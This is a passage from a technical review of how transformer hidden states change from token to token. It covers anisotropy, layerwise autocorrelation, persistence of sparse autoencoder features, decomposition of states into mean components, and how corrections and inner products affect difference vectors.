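A likely reason is the extreme state at the first token. For example, if the first state in a ten-word sentence were (30, 0) and the other nine were all (0, 1), the sentence average would be (3, 0.9), which points mostly toward the first state. The average cosine between the words' states and the sentence average would be only 0.35, even though nine of the states are identical. Random pairs drawn from many such sentences would have an average cosine of 0.82, so the corrected score would be −0.47. If something similar happened in GPT-2, we can learn very little from a score near 0 about how ordinary words relate to their neighbours.

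Later studies find more structure partly because they compare states at specific lags instead of comparing each with an average, and because they use passages much longer than ten words, in which a topic has time to persist. Some also subtract a separate mean for each position, which prevents the first token from distorting the rest. But the later studies also use newer models, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

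### Autocorrelation in five models

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) report the most thorough measurements in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M on English text from WikiText and The Pile. For each measurement, they cut 500 samples to the same length and compared the state at the last token with the state k tokens earlier. They subtracted the average state at each position across the samples, then rescaled the dot products to give a cosine.

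If each word's vector has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else, the dot product of two vectors is 1 when the same word occurs at both positions and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the mean makes the average dot product equal to the probability that the word repeats at that lag, minus the probability that two independently drawn words match. In deeper layers, the same calculation detects any content that the model encodes at both positions, if it uses similar directions each time. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a model need not do this, and their measure would miss a topic that the model encodes in a different direction at each position.

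In all five models, the autocorrelation at a given lag was generally higher in deeper layers, although the curves for Pythia crossed in places. It decayed within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest layers it levelled off and stayed above zero for the rest of the sample. The integrated autocorrelation, which is the sum over all lags, also rose roughly steadily with depth.

Gradual change would not produce a flat tail, so Cagnetta and Acevedo ran a shuffled control on Gemma 2 2B. They computed the states as usual, then randomly reordered the positions within each text. As expected, the autocorrelation no longer depended on the lag. But it didn't fall to zero, and what remained still increased with depth.

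The remaining level comes from the sequence mean, the average state within a single text. Let g be the sequence mean after subtracting the common mean, so that u_t = g + d_t, where d_t is the part that changes from position to position. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the order of the d_t but leaves g in place, and the average dot product between two different positions is then almost exactly ‖g‖². If q is the share of s² that g accounts for, and r(k) is the autocorrelation of the changing part, then

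ρ(k) ≈ q + (1 − q)r(k)

This has the same form as the raw-cosine formula. Content that stays constant within a text inflates the autocorrelation in the same way that the common mean inflates the cosine. In the earlier example, where ρ(1) = 0.3, suppose that the sequence mean accounts for 20% of the variance. Then r(1) is only 0.125. Of the cosine of 0.93 between neighbours, 0.90 comes from the common mean, 0.02 from what is constant in the text, and 0.01 from the two tokens being adjacent. (In the imaginary Topic model, which switches between law and cookery, q is 0.9 and r(1) is 0.)

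When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the sequence mean as well, the level tail disappeared and the pattern across layers changed. The integrated autocorrelation grew through the first half of each network and then roughly levelled off, except in Gemma 2 9B, where it fell slightly. Most of the extra similarity in the deepest layers therefore comes from an offset shared by every token in the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo relate the new pattern to a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which tracked the dominant concept readable from each hidden state and found that its autocorrelation was largest in intermediate layers.

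The sequence mean can reflect real content, such as a text's language and subject, which is useful to encode at every token. But the mean is constant across the sequence, so only the similarity that remains after subtracting it can clearly support the claim that similarity fades with distance. A short sample also can't separate content that never changes from content that changes over thousands of tokens, because subtracting the mean removes most of both.

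To limit the influence of dominant coordinates, Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped each sample's values in each layer to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which changes a tenth of all values. They repeated the measurement without clipping for Gemma 2 9B and got nearly the same curves. Repeating it for Qwen3-8B would be more reassuring, because in some samples that model has an enormous state at another token as well as the first.

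### A synthetic language with known structure

Real text doesn't come with a list of what a model should remember, so Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a five-layer transformer on an artificial language in which every hidden cause is known. To produce a sentence, a program draws one of 32 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols according to fixed rules. It then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on, reaching 32 tokens after five rounds. Each hidden symbol governs a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to every hidden symbol.

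After training, the model's predictions were close to the best possible at every position. Cagnetta and Acevedo then fitted each hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each token and hidden symbol in the sentence. They call the set of vectors for a symbol its code. From this fit, they could calculate how much autocorrelation each code would produce if it were the only thing the two states shared.

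In layer 4, the model starts to encode a block's symbol strongly once it has read the whole block, and keeps encoding it until the enclosing block ends. At position 31, it still encodes the symbols for the pair that ended at position 30, the block of four that ended at 28 and the block of eight that ended at 24. The autocorrelation, measured back from position 31, should therefore drop after lags 1, 3 and 7. It fell by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4, and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

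According to Cagnetta and Acevedo, persistent codes account for 55 to 95% of the measured autocorrelation in this layer. The three symbols just described account for 74 to 83% at lags 4 to 7, but only 32 to 52% at lags 1 to 3. At those short lags, symbols for blocks that the model hasn't finished reading add another 14 to 19%, and 30 to 44% comes from something that no sum of separate codes can capture, such as a response to a particular combination of symbols.

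Persistent content is also a small part of the state. At position 31 in layer 4, the current token accounts for 36% of the variance, and the three persistent symbols account for 17%, 4% and 1%. A model can carry useful information forward while most of the state changes at each step.

The sudden drops make it hard to infer gradual change from an autocorrelation curve. In one imaginary process, Drift, each new u_t is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. In another, Jump, u_t stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a new random value. Both have an autocorrelation of 0.9^k at lag k and the same average squared step, but Drift moves a little at every token, while Jump usually doesn't move and occasionally moves a long way.

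In the synthetic language, the code for a block of eight disappears when the larger block ends, as in Jump, but it also weakens before then, from 52% of the variance at position 24 to 1% at position 31. In real text, phrases and topics end at irregular places, so averaging over many texts could produce a smoothly falling similarity curve even if the changes in every individual text are abrupt.

The synthetic model also shows that autocorrelation doesn't always grow with depth. Autocorrelation was two to four times smaller in layer 4 than in layer 3 at lags 1 to 7. It was negative at lag 1 in layer 5, which is organized around the model's next prediction.

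Before training, hidden states already had some autocorrelation, which was the same at every lag and rose from about 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Untrained attention spreads its weight almost evenly, so it adds much the same thing to the hidden state at each position in a text. Training removed this uniform similarity and then produced the steps in autocorrelation, starting with short lags and moving to longer ones. Each step appeared after the model had learned the corresponding level of the language. These results come from one set of rules and one training run, so the exact values could differ with others.

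### How long features stay active

The hidden causes are unknown in real text, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder features in their place. For the 1,000 most active features in each layer, they counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active and averaged this over all the times it switched on.

In Gemma 2 2B, on The Pile, the average run of consecutive tokens on which a feature was active grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in later ones. After shuffling the positions within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Since shuffling doesn't change how often a feature is active, the increase with depth must depend on token order.

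But an average run of 1.8 tokens is still very short. It means an active feature has about a 44% chance of staying active at the next token, which counts against the small-steps claim. It also fits the scattered activations described in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. Run lengths vary widely, though, and some features in deeper layers stay active for tens of tokens.

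Some runs may look short because sparse autoencoders set small activations to zero, so a weak feature can seem to vanish for a token and then return. When Cagnetta and Acevedo ignored gaps of one token, the average run became 10 to 44% longer, depending on the layer, but most runs were still short.

Layers with longer runs also had more autocorrelation. Across the layers of each model, the correlation between average run length and integrated autocorrelation ranged from 0.59 to 0.92. Both tend to rise with depth, which is enough to make them correlated, so these figures alone are weak evidence that one causes the other. A more informative result is that subtracting the sequence mean increased the correlation in eight of ten combinations of model and corpus. The correlation fell only for Gemma 2 9B, on both corpora.

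Methods designed to find slow features can't show whether hidden states themselves change slowly. The features in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* are smooth partly because of the training objective. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale and accumulates its activations across tokens. The slow features look smooth after this accumulation, but their activations at individual tokens are less smooth than the baseline's. The method combines information spread over many tokens into a slowly changing signal.

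### Removing persistent features

Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed features directly. They chose 500 long runs in the deepest layer with an available sparse autoencoder. In each run, they deleted the feature's direction from every state except the last, then measured how much the similarity to the last state fell.

| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control |
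|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9% | 5.8–7.5% | 58.8–68.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2% | 4.6–6.2% | 53.0–53.1% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2–13.3% | 18.0–24.3% | 43.7–60.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4% | 4.4–5.6% | 64.3–68.1% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3% | 10.3–20.3% | 65.8–67.6% | 0.1–0.2% |

The ranges cover the two corpora. The control feature was active only at the start of the run, and deleting it had almost no effect.

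Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. Deleting a unit direction w from an earlier state h_t changes its dot product with the last state h_e by −(h_t · w)(h_e · w). This change can be large only if both states have a large component along w, which is likely when the chosen feature is active at both. The experiment is therefore more useful for estimating how much a persistent feature contributes than for proving that it contributes.

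The control feature was also weaker. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, deleting it removed a median of 0.29% of the squared length where both features were active, compared with 1.2% for the persistent feature. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the effect depended only on the amount removed, a deletion one quarter as large should have reduced the similarity by about 0.75%, not the observed 0.0%.

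A further comparison was between the edited states and those of the three tokens just after the run, where the feature was no longer active. The effect of deleting the feature almost disappeared in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-160M, deleting it still caused a reduction of 7 to 9%, over half as large as during the run. The direction deleted from Pythia must therefore carry something that remains in later states even when the feature is inactive in the autoencoder, so "persistent feature" is a less exact description for that model.

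No single feature accounts for much of the similarity. Deleting every feature the autoencoder could identify still left between about a third and just over half of it. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this remainder to imperfect reconstruction of the states.

### Reconstructing a state from earlier ones

Lubana and colleagues compared hidden states at lags of 5 to 20 tokens throughout samples from The Pile, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity at a given lag changed noticeably with position. For comparison, they made a surrogate by replacing each similarity value with the average for that lag over all positions, which removes any dependence on position.

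They conclude that hidden states are non-stationary, meaning that their statistics change as the text goes on. This is probably right, but the measurement doesn't show that the autocorrelation itself changes. They say they used cosine similarity and don't mention subtracting a mean. In the formula A + (1 − A)ρ(k), a change in either A or ρ would change the cosine.

Another of their measurements suggests that A does change. They estimate how many directions the states use at each position as 1 divided by the average squared cosine between states from different texts. This estimate rises steadily with position in both models, so states from different texts become less alike as the texts go on. If this happens because the common mean becomes relatively weaker, raw cosines at every lag would fall with position even if ρ(k) stayed the same. Subtracting a separate mean at each position, as Cagnetta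 and Acevedo do, would distinguish a weaker mean from a change in ρ(k).

Lubana and colleagues also report that the 500 tokens before a state can explain up to 80% of its variance. Here they do subtract a mean. They then find the combination of the 500 earlier states closest to the current one and calculate how much of the variance that combination reproduces.

However, 500 vectors can reproduce a good deal of almost any other vector. Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random vectors would on average reproduce 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance of an unrelated vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 coordinates, they would reproduce 12%. These figures assume that the variance is spread evenly over all directions. If 200 directions contained 80% of it, 500 states from unrelated texts could reproduce most of that 80%, because together they would cover nearly all of those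 directions.

Settling this would require repeating the calculation with 500 states from other texts, processed in the same way. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their results, but they don't explain how they computed it where they describe the projection and the surrogates. The 80% is best treated as an upper limit on what a weighted sum of the 500 earlier states could predict, because the calculation uses the current state to find the best weights. In a real forecast, the weights would have to be chosen before the current state was known.

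### How far back the context matters

A hidden state can depend on a distant token without resembling the state at that token. For example, attention can retrieve a name from a thousand tokens earlier, and the model can use it in a different way. Researchers measure dependence by changing the earlier text and checking whether the later state changes.

Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the tokens in the early part of a long text and measured the cosine similarity between the final tokens' states before and after shuffling. They subtracted the average cosine similarity between random states, so a high score means that shuffling made little difference. They tested six models of about 0.5 billion parameters, which they trained themselves, and four larger Llama models.

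When Sun and Hsieh shuffled progressively more of the text from the beginning, most models' scores fell sharply only as the shuffled part approached the final tokens, so most of the influence came from nearby text. The exceptions were two models tested on sequences longer than they were trained on. One of these, a small transformer with rotary position encoding (a common way to represent the distance between tokens), responded about equally to shuffling anywhere in the earlier text. They interpret this as sensitivity to noise, not as a better use of distant information.

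Their score is hard to compare between models, for the same reason as Ethayarajh's. If random states have an average cosine of 0.95, even a state that shuffling doesn't affect scores only 0.05, which looks like strong dependence on the distant text. Sun and Hsieh acknowledge that high anisotropy was the main reason for the two exceptions' low scores. Dividing by 1 − A would have made the scores easier to interpret. The sharp fall in the other models is more convincing, because it comes from comparing different amounts of shuffling within the same model.

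How far a token's influence reaches also depends on the layer. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), as described by Cagnetta and Acevedo, altered individual tokens and found that their influence declines exponentially with distance in early layers but follows a power law in deeper ones. An exponential decline reduces influence by the same proportion with each additional token of distance, whereas a power law does so with each doubling of the distance, so distant tokens keep much more of their influence.

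Predictions improve with context in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a model's average prediction error falls approximately as a power law with position in the text. Models also learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones, the same order as in the synthetic language. Distant text therefore still helps a little, but this doesn't require distant or even adjacent states to be similar, because attention only has to retrieve the useful part of an earlier state, however different the rest is.

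## What subtraction removes and what it leaves

Much of the similarity between neighbouring states comes from vectors that are constant throughout a text, or across all texts, and subtraction removes these exactly. The difference h_{t+1} − h_t is mostly content specific to one of the two tokens. A few coordinates can still dominate it, and its length and direction depend on how researchers rescale the states.

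### Splitting the hidden state

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write each hidden state as the sum of four vectors: the common mean m, a position mean p_t, a sequence mean g, and a remainder. p_t is the average of the states at position t over many texts, minus m, and g is the average of the states in one sequence, minus m. The remainder is whatever is left, so the sum is always exact. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) makes a similar split but leaves g in the remainder, which it calls the semantic vector.

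Song and Zhong mostly studied the averages. They note that the remainder is not negligible and contains information about individual tokens. To follow that information through a subtraction, it helps to divide the remainder into three:

h_t = m + p_t + g + c_t + w_t + e_t

Here c_t is content that lasts for several tokens but not the whole text, such as the fact that the current passage is inside a quotation. The vector w_t is what the current token contributes wherever it appears, and e_t is whatever depends on the combination of token and context.

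Subtracting m from a token's average state gives an estimate of w_t. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, computed average states for six models, using about 12 million tokens of book text. In the sixth layer of BERT, the states of "once" have an average squared length of 494, and those of "winked" 486. The average state of "winked" has a squared length of 405, so 17% of the total varies with context, compared with 51% for "once". In deeper layers, the variance between different tokens shrinks relative to the variance within each token, which suggests that w_t becomes a smaller part of the state.

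Persistent content is harder to isolate in ordinary text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that have to infer a hidden task, known to the researchers, from a sequence. Late in the sequence, the task and the current token together explain most of the variance in the hidden states. They explain less near the beginning, because the model has not yet inferred the task. A text's topic may behave the same way. The topic stays constant, but the model's encoding of it has to build up over the first part of the text, and this build-up belongs to c_t, not g.

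Subtracting neighbouring states gives

h_{t+1} − h_t = (p_{t+1} − p_t) + (c_{t+1} − c_t) + (w_{t+1} − w_t) + (e_{t+1} − e_t)

Subtracting the embedding at one position from the embedding at another removes the common mean m and the text's own offset g, because any vector that is the same at both positions cancels. This works even if neither m nor g can be estimated well.

### How much each part contributes to a step

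The average squared step length is 2s²(1 − ρ(1)), where s² is again the average squared length of a state after subtracting the common mean. Each of the two states contributes s², and their dot product, which averages s²ρ(1), is subtracted twice.

The same formula works for each part separately if the parts are uncorrelated with each other. A part that accounts for a share a of s² and has autocorrelation r contributes 2s²a(1 − r). It contributes nothing if it is constant (r = 1), and twice its variance if it is unrelated from one token to the next (r = 0). The table applies this to an imaginary model in which the common mean makes up 90% of a state's squared length.

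| Part of the state | Share of the state's squared length | Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Share of the squared step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mean | 90% | constant | 0% |
| Position mean | 1% | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| Text's own offset | 2% | 1 | 0% |
| Persistent content | 2% | 0.90 | 4% |
| Token-specific content | 4% | 0 | 80% |
| Remainder | 1% | 0.20 | 16% |

Token-specific content makes up only 4% of the state but 80% of the step. Before subtraction, persistent content has half the squared length of token-specific content, and afterward it has a twentieth. Subtraction is therefore useful for removing slow content but, on average, not for studying it.

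Individual steps can differ from this average. Suppose persistent content stays exactly the same for nine steps and changes completely on the tenth. It then contributes nothing to the first nine steps and makes the tenth about 19% longer. A study could detect this difference across many texts, but in a single text the ordinary variation between tokens might easily hide it.

The token-specific part of the step is w_{t+1} − w_t, so it depends on the old token as much as the new one. The difference contains "volcano" minus "the" in "the volcano", and "volcano" minus "dormant" in "dormant volcano". A step can be long because the previous token was unusual, even if the new one adds little. Each token's content also appears in two successive steps with opposite signs, which affects the angle between those steps.

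For this reason, reading a difference vector as the meaning of the latest token is risky. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) more cautiously assumes that the difference between two representations combines contributions from several concepts. When the representations come from neighbouring tokens, some of these concepts are ones the text has just moved on from.

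### Position effects and the first token

The position mean doesn't cancel exactly, but it changes slowly in most language models. Song and Zhong found that the position means p_t trace a continuous, often spiral-shaped curve in few dimensions, about 11 in GPT-2 and 9 in Llama 2. They compared the size of the means with that of the states by dividing the operator norm of the means (their extent along their strongest direction) by the operator norm of the states after subtracting m.

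| Model | Relative size of position means |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | 0.07–0.21 |

The ranges cover different collections of text. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each position to the starting vectors, while BLOOM and Llama 2 don't, which probably explains much of the gap. Each figure describes only the strongest direction, so it is not a share of variance. An extreme state at the first token would also count as a position effect, because every text has a first token. If the averages include that state, it could inflate the figure for GPT-2.

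If the position mean p_t moves slowly along a curve, it changes little between neighbouring tokens but can change a lot over a longer distance. For example, if p_t goes round a circle of radius R once every 128 tokens, neighbouring position means are only 0.05R apart, but those 64 tokens apart are on opposite sides of the circle, 2R apart. Averaging can also bring position effects back, because the mean of h_{t+1} − h_t over many texts at the same t is exactly p_{t+1} − p_t, however small that is compared with an individual step.

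Smooth position means are not evidence that a text's content changes smoothly. When Song and Zhong gave BLOOM sequences of random tokens, the position means kept their smooth, low-dimensional shape, even though the sequences had no content to develop. Position means are also not smooth in every model. A small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition problems had visible breaks in its position means, so subtracting neighbouring embeddings in that model would leave large position effects at the breaks.

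The first token is the main exception in ordinary language models. Its state has extreme activations that the second token's state lacks, so they dominate the difference between the two. It is safer to leave this difference out and to check for other enormous states.

### High-variance coordinates survive

The average squared step in coordinate i is 2σ_i²(1 − ρ_i), where σ_i² is the coordinate's variance and ρ_i is its autocorrelation. This depends on the coordinate's variance but not on its mean. A coordinate with a large, nearly constant value therefore contributes little to the difference, while one that varies widely contributes a lot unless it changes slowly from token to token.

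Timkey and van Schijndel's removal tests show both cases. They chose which coordinates to remove by contribution to the cosine when testing cosines, and by variance when testing distances. In BERT's layer 5, after they removed one coordinate in each test, the new cosines explained only 38% of the variance in the original cosines, but the new distances explained 99% of the variance in the original distances. This is expected if the coordinate that dominated the cosine had a large mean and a modest variance.

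GPT-2 shows the opposite pattern. In its layer 8, cosines without the top three coordinates still explained 80% of the variance in the originals, while distances without the top three explained less than 1%. Using distances instead of cosines is therefore no protection against dominant coordinates. (The distance figures printed for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures in every layer, which looks like a copying error, so they don't help to decide which pattern is more common.)

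Those distances are between random pairs, and neighbouring pairs could behave differently. With inputs of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, but only 0.8% of neighbouring pairs do. Full stops also produce extreme values in some coordinates, and each one affects both the step into it and the step out of it. Step length could therefore reflect punctuation while appearing to reflect the ends of sentences.

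Dominant coordinates also affect the angle between two differences. Two independent, isotropic vectors with 768 coordinates have an average absolute cosine of √(2/(768π)), or 0.029. Now suppose that one coordinate follows a normal distribution and carries half of the variance, while the other 767 share the rest equally. The other coordinates nearly cancel in the dot product, which leaves mainly the product of the two values in the dominant coordinate. The average absolute cosine rises to about 0.27. If the coordinate carries 90% of the variance, the average is about 0.61. (The 0.27 and 0.61 are original calculations for a simplified case, not published measurements.)

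The two vectors in these examples are still independent, and their average signed cosine is still 0. A researcher who measured an average absolute cosine of 0.27 and compared it with 0.029 would wrongly conclude that the vectors were strongly aligned. Barenholtz's measure of kept direction uses absolute cosines, so the right baseline depends on both the number of coordinates and how unevenly the variance is spread.

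### Corrections that change differences and corrections that don't

Researchers often correct for anisotropy by subtracting the common mean from every state. This can change the cosine between two states a great deal, but it has no effect on their difference:

(h_{t+1} − m) − (h_t − m) = h_{t+1} − h_t

A study that subtracts one fixed mean and then measures differences has corrected nothing.

More generally, suppose a correction subtracts m and then multiplies by a fixed matrix A. The mean cancels as before, and the difference becomes A(h_{t+1} − h_t), so the correction changes the difference only through A.

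| Correction to the states | Effect on cosines between states | Effect on differences |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the common mean | Changes them | None |
| Subtract position means | Changes them | Removes p_{t+1} − p_t |
| Standardize each coordinate | Changes them | Divides coordinate i by σ_i |
| Remove the top principal components | Changes them | Removes those directions |
| Whiten | Changes them | Divides each principal direction by its standard deviation |
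| Scale each state to length 1 | None | Changes lengths and directions, and can bring back the common mean |

Standardizing prevents a high-variance coordinate from dominating just because of its scale, but it equalizes variance across states, not across steps. For example, a slow coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and an autocorrelation of 0.99 contributes 2 to the average squared step before standardizing, as does a fast one with a standard deviation of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0. Afterward, the slow one contributes 0.02 and the fast one still contributes 2. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences works better for finding steps that are unusual for each coordinate.

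Removing the top principal components eliminates high-variance directions that don't line up with single coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components and compared the resulting cosines with human judgments of word similarity. The cosines matched the judgments better in most layers, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The best number to remove varied, and in RoBERTa removing only one worked better than removing seven. No number helped much in GPT-2's last layer.

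Unlike standardizing, whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. It rotates the states to their principal components, then divides each component by its standard deviation. Dividing by a very small standard deviation can magnify rounding errors. Suppose 100 of 768 directions contain content with a variance of 1, and the other 668 contain only rounding errors with a variance of 0.0001. If neighbouring states are independent, the errors make up less than 0.1% of the average squared step. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, so the errors make up 668/768 of the average squared step, or 87%.

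Estimating the variances is also a problem, because a sample with fewer states than coordinates has no variance in some directions, and whitening would then divide by zero. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Their matrix describing how output vectors vary becomes nearly singular when a model is confident about the next token, so they added a small constant α to the variance in every direction before inverting the matrix. In the example above, an α of 0.01 would reduce the errors' share of the whitened step from 87% to about 6%. But a larger α also suppresses real content that rarely changes, because that content has low variance too.

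Scaling every state to length 1 doesn't change the cosines between states, but it can put the common mean back into their differences. If the common mean m is (10, 0), the neighbouring states (10, 1) and (10, 7.5) differ by (0, 6.5), because m cancels. Their lengths are about 10.05 and 12.5, so scaling turns them into (0.995, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.60), which differ by (−0.20, 0.50). The −0.20 appears only because scaling divides the same mean by a different length in each state.

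Scaling states can still make sense because, in many transformers, the attention and MLP steps take a normalized copy of the hidden state as input, so a difference in length alone may have little effect on what the next layer computes. The problem is also smaller where lengths vary little. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the average squared length hardly varies between tokens in the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, which they attribute to the normalization in those models. Where lengths do vary, subtracting m before scaling keeps the mean out but also discards the length of the varying part.

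### Which steps count as long

All of these corrections amount to choosing an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that determines their lengths and the angle between them. Training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product, even though it seems like the natural default.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show why two models could make identical predictions and have quite different step lengths and angles. A model's predictions depend on its final hidden state h only through the scores h · e_w, where e_w is the output vector of word w. Doubling the first coordinate of every final state and halving the first coordinate of every output vector would leave all the scores unchanged, but it would turn the perpendicular steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of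 0.6. The same argument works for any invertible matrix.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes a causal inner product, chosen to reflect meaning by making the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable.

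To find such an inner product, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice but still leaves one free number for each dimension. They have no principle for setting these numbers, and choose the simplest option. For two differences a and b between output vectors, this gives

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counting equally. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) points out, this is the same as whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

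It would be a mistake to conclude that hidden states also need whitening. To keep the scores the same, the hidden states must change in the opposite way to the output vectors. Whitening multiplies the output vectors by C^(−1/2), so it multiplies the hidden states by C^(1/2). For a step δ = h_{t+1} − h_t, the squared length is therefore

δᵀ C δ

The step changes the score of word w by δ · e_w, and δᵀ C δ is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary. A step that raises every score equally has length 0, as it should, because it leaves the prediction unchanged. Because the formula doesn't invert C, it doesn't magnify directions in which the output vectors barely vary. A coordinate that varies widely but hardly affects the scores, as some seem to in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, would add little to the length.

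However, changes in scores differ from changes in probabilities, as Park and colleagues emphasize in their 2026 paper. Suppose a step raises the score of "queen" by 1 relative to "king", and these are the only plausible words. If they started out equally likely, the probability of "queen" rises from 50% to 73%. If the score of "queen" was already 5 higher, its probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The uniform covariance C gives both steps the same length.

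They argue that states that produce similar predictions should count as close, and they compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a very short step δ from a state h, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀ C_h δ, where C_h is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the model's probabilities at h. The length of a step therefore depends on where it starts. Steps between neighbouring tokens are often too long for this approximation, because a single new word can replace nearly all the plausible continuations. It would be better to compute the divergence directly for these steps.

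Neither proposal shows how to measure differences in the middle layers, where later layers still have to transform the state before it reaches the output vectors. Park and colleagues tested the 2026 method only at the output and left intermediate layers to future work. Researchers also dispute how much perpendicular concepts prove. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that similar results for categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. This is a fair objection to relying on perpendicularity alone, because almost any two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

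*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same. A result about difference vectors that holds under only one reasonable inner product may reflect that inner product more than the model.

### Small edits can move a state a long way

Even with a suitable inner product, a long step doesn't always mean that a text has added much information. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) replaced one random letter in each of 68,725 words from Wikipedia and compared the final-layer states before and after. They tested versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BLOOM, with and without a 100-word passage around the edited word. When the tokenizer split a word into several tokens, they averaged the states.

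They used both the cosine and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the coordinates rank by size and so limits the influence of any single coordinate. For isolated words, the average cosine was close to 1 in several models, including the smallest GPT-2. But for words that were originally one token, the rank correlation was only 0.2 to 0.5, indicating a large change that the raw cosine did not show.

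Adding context helped BERT and XLNet but had almost no effect on BLOOM, RoBERTa and the larger GPT-2 models. With 100 words of context, the rank correlation for single-token words still averaged about 0.5. The tokenizer seems to be the main reason for this sensitivity to spelling changes. When "contenders" becomes "contelders", for example, BERT's tokens change from "contender" and "s" to "con", "tel" and "ders". Words already split into many tokens were much less sensitive.

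The one-letter changes tested by Matthews and colleagues show that spelling and tokenization can move a state a long way while the surrounding text stays the same. A misspelling would change both the step into the word and the step out of it, and either could look like a shift in content. The paper's conclusion that one changed letter removes 40 to 60% of a word's semantic identity goes further than the data, because a rank correlation of 0.5 doesn't measure how much meaning is missing. A random letter can also turn a word into a different word or into nonsense, and a model should represent those differently.

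### Controls for a difference measure

A shuffled control, like the one Cagnetta and Acevedo used for autocorrelation, shows how much of a result depends on token order. The average squared step length in the original order, divided by the average after shuffling, is approximately 1 − r(1), where r(1) is the autocorrelation between neighbouring states after subtracting the sequence mean. A ratio of 0.875 means r(1) is about 0.125. If the ratio is 1, neighbouring states are on average no closer than other pairs from the same text.

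Shuffling can give misleading results if position effects are still in the data. It disrupts the smooth sequence of position means as well as the order of the text's content, so the position means need to be subtracted first. The first token also needs to be removed, because it has one neighbour in its original place but nearly always two after shuffling. If its extreme state dominates the squared step lengths, shuffling will almost double their average, and the original order will look smooth even if all the other states are independent.

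Matched token pairs control for token-specific content. To test whether steps respond to a change of topic, one could compare steps from a full stop to "The" where the topic changes with steps between the same tokens where it continues. The average contribution of each token is then the same in both cases. Park, Choe and Veitch define concepts using even closer matches, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," which differ in one respect and end with the same token. Matching still leaves some unrelated variation, because the states of a word like "once" vary a great deal with context for reasons that may have nothing to do with the topic.

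To check for dominant coordinates, one can repeat the measurement without the coordinates that vary most between neighbouring tokens, using separate texts to choose them. Removing only one isn't enough, as the distances in GPT-2 show. A result that disappears after the removal depended on those coordinates, but they may still contain information that the model uses.

Finding out whether the model uses the direction of a difference requires a causal test, which adds the difference to a hidden state and checks whether the predictions change as expected. The difference must come from one text and be added to a hidden state from another, because adding h_{t+1} − h_t to h_t just gives h_{t+1}, which the later layers will process as usual. A random vector of the same length should not have the same effect.

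In their 2026 experiments, Park and colleagues averaged states for contexts with and without a concept, such as "She is the" and "He is the", and used the difference between the averages as a direction. Adding such directions to the final states in Gemma-3-4B made the intended words more likely. For some concepts it also moved probability to unrelated words, so a test of these directions should measure the probabilities of unrelated words as well as the intended ones.

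## Angles between successive differences

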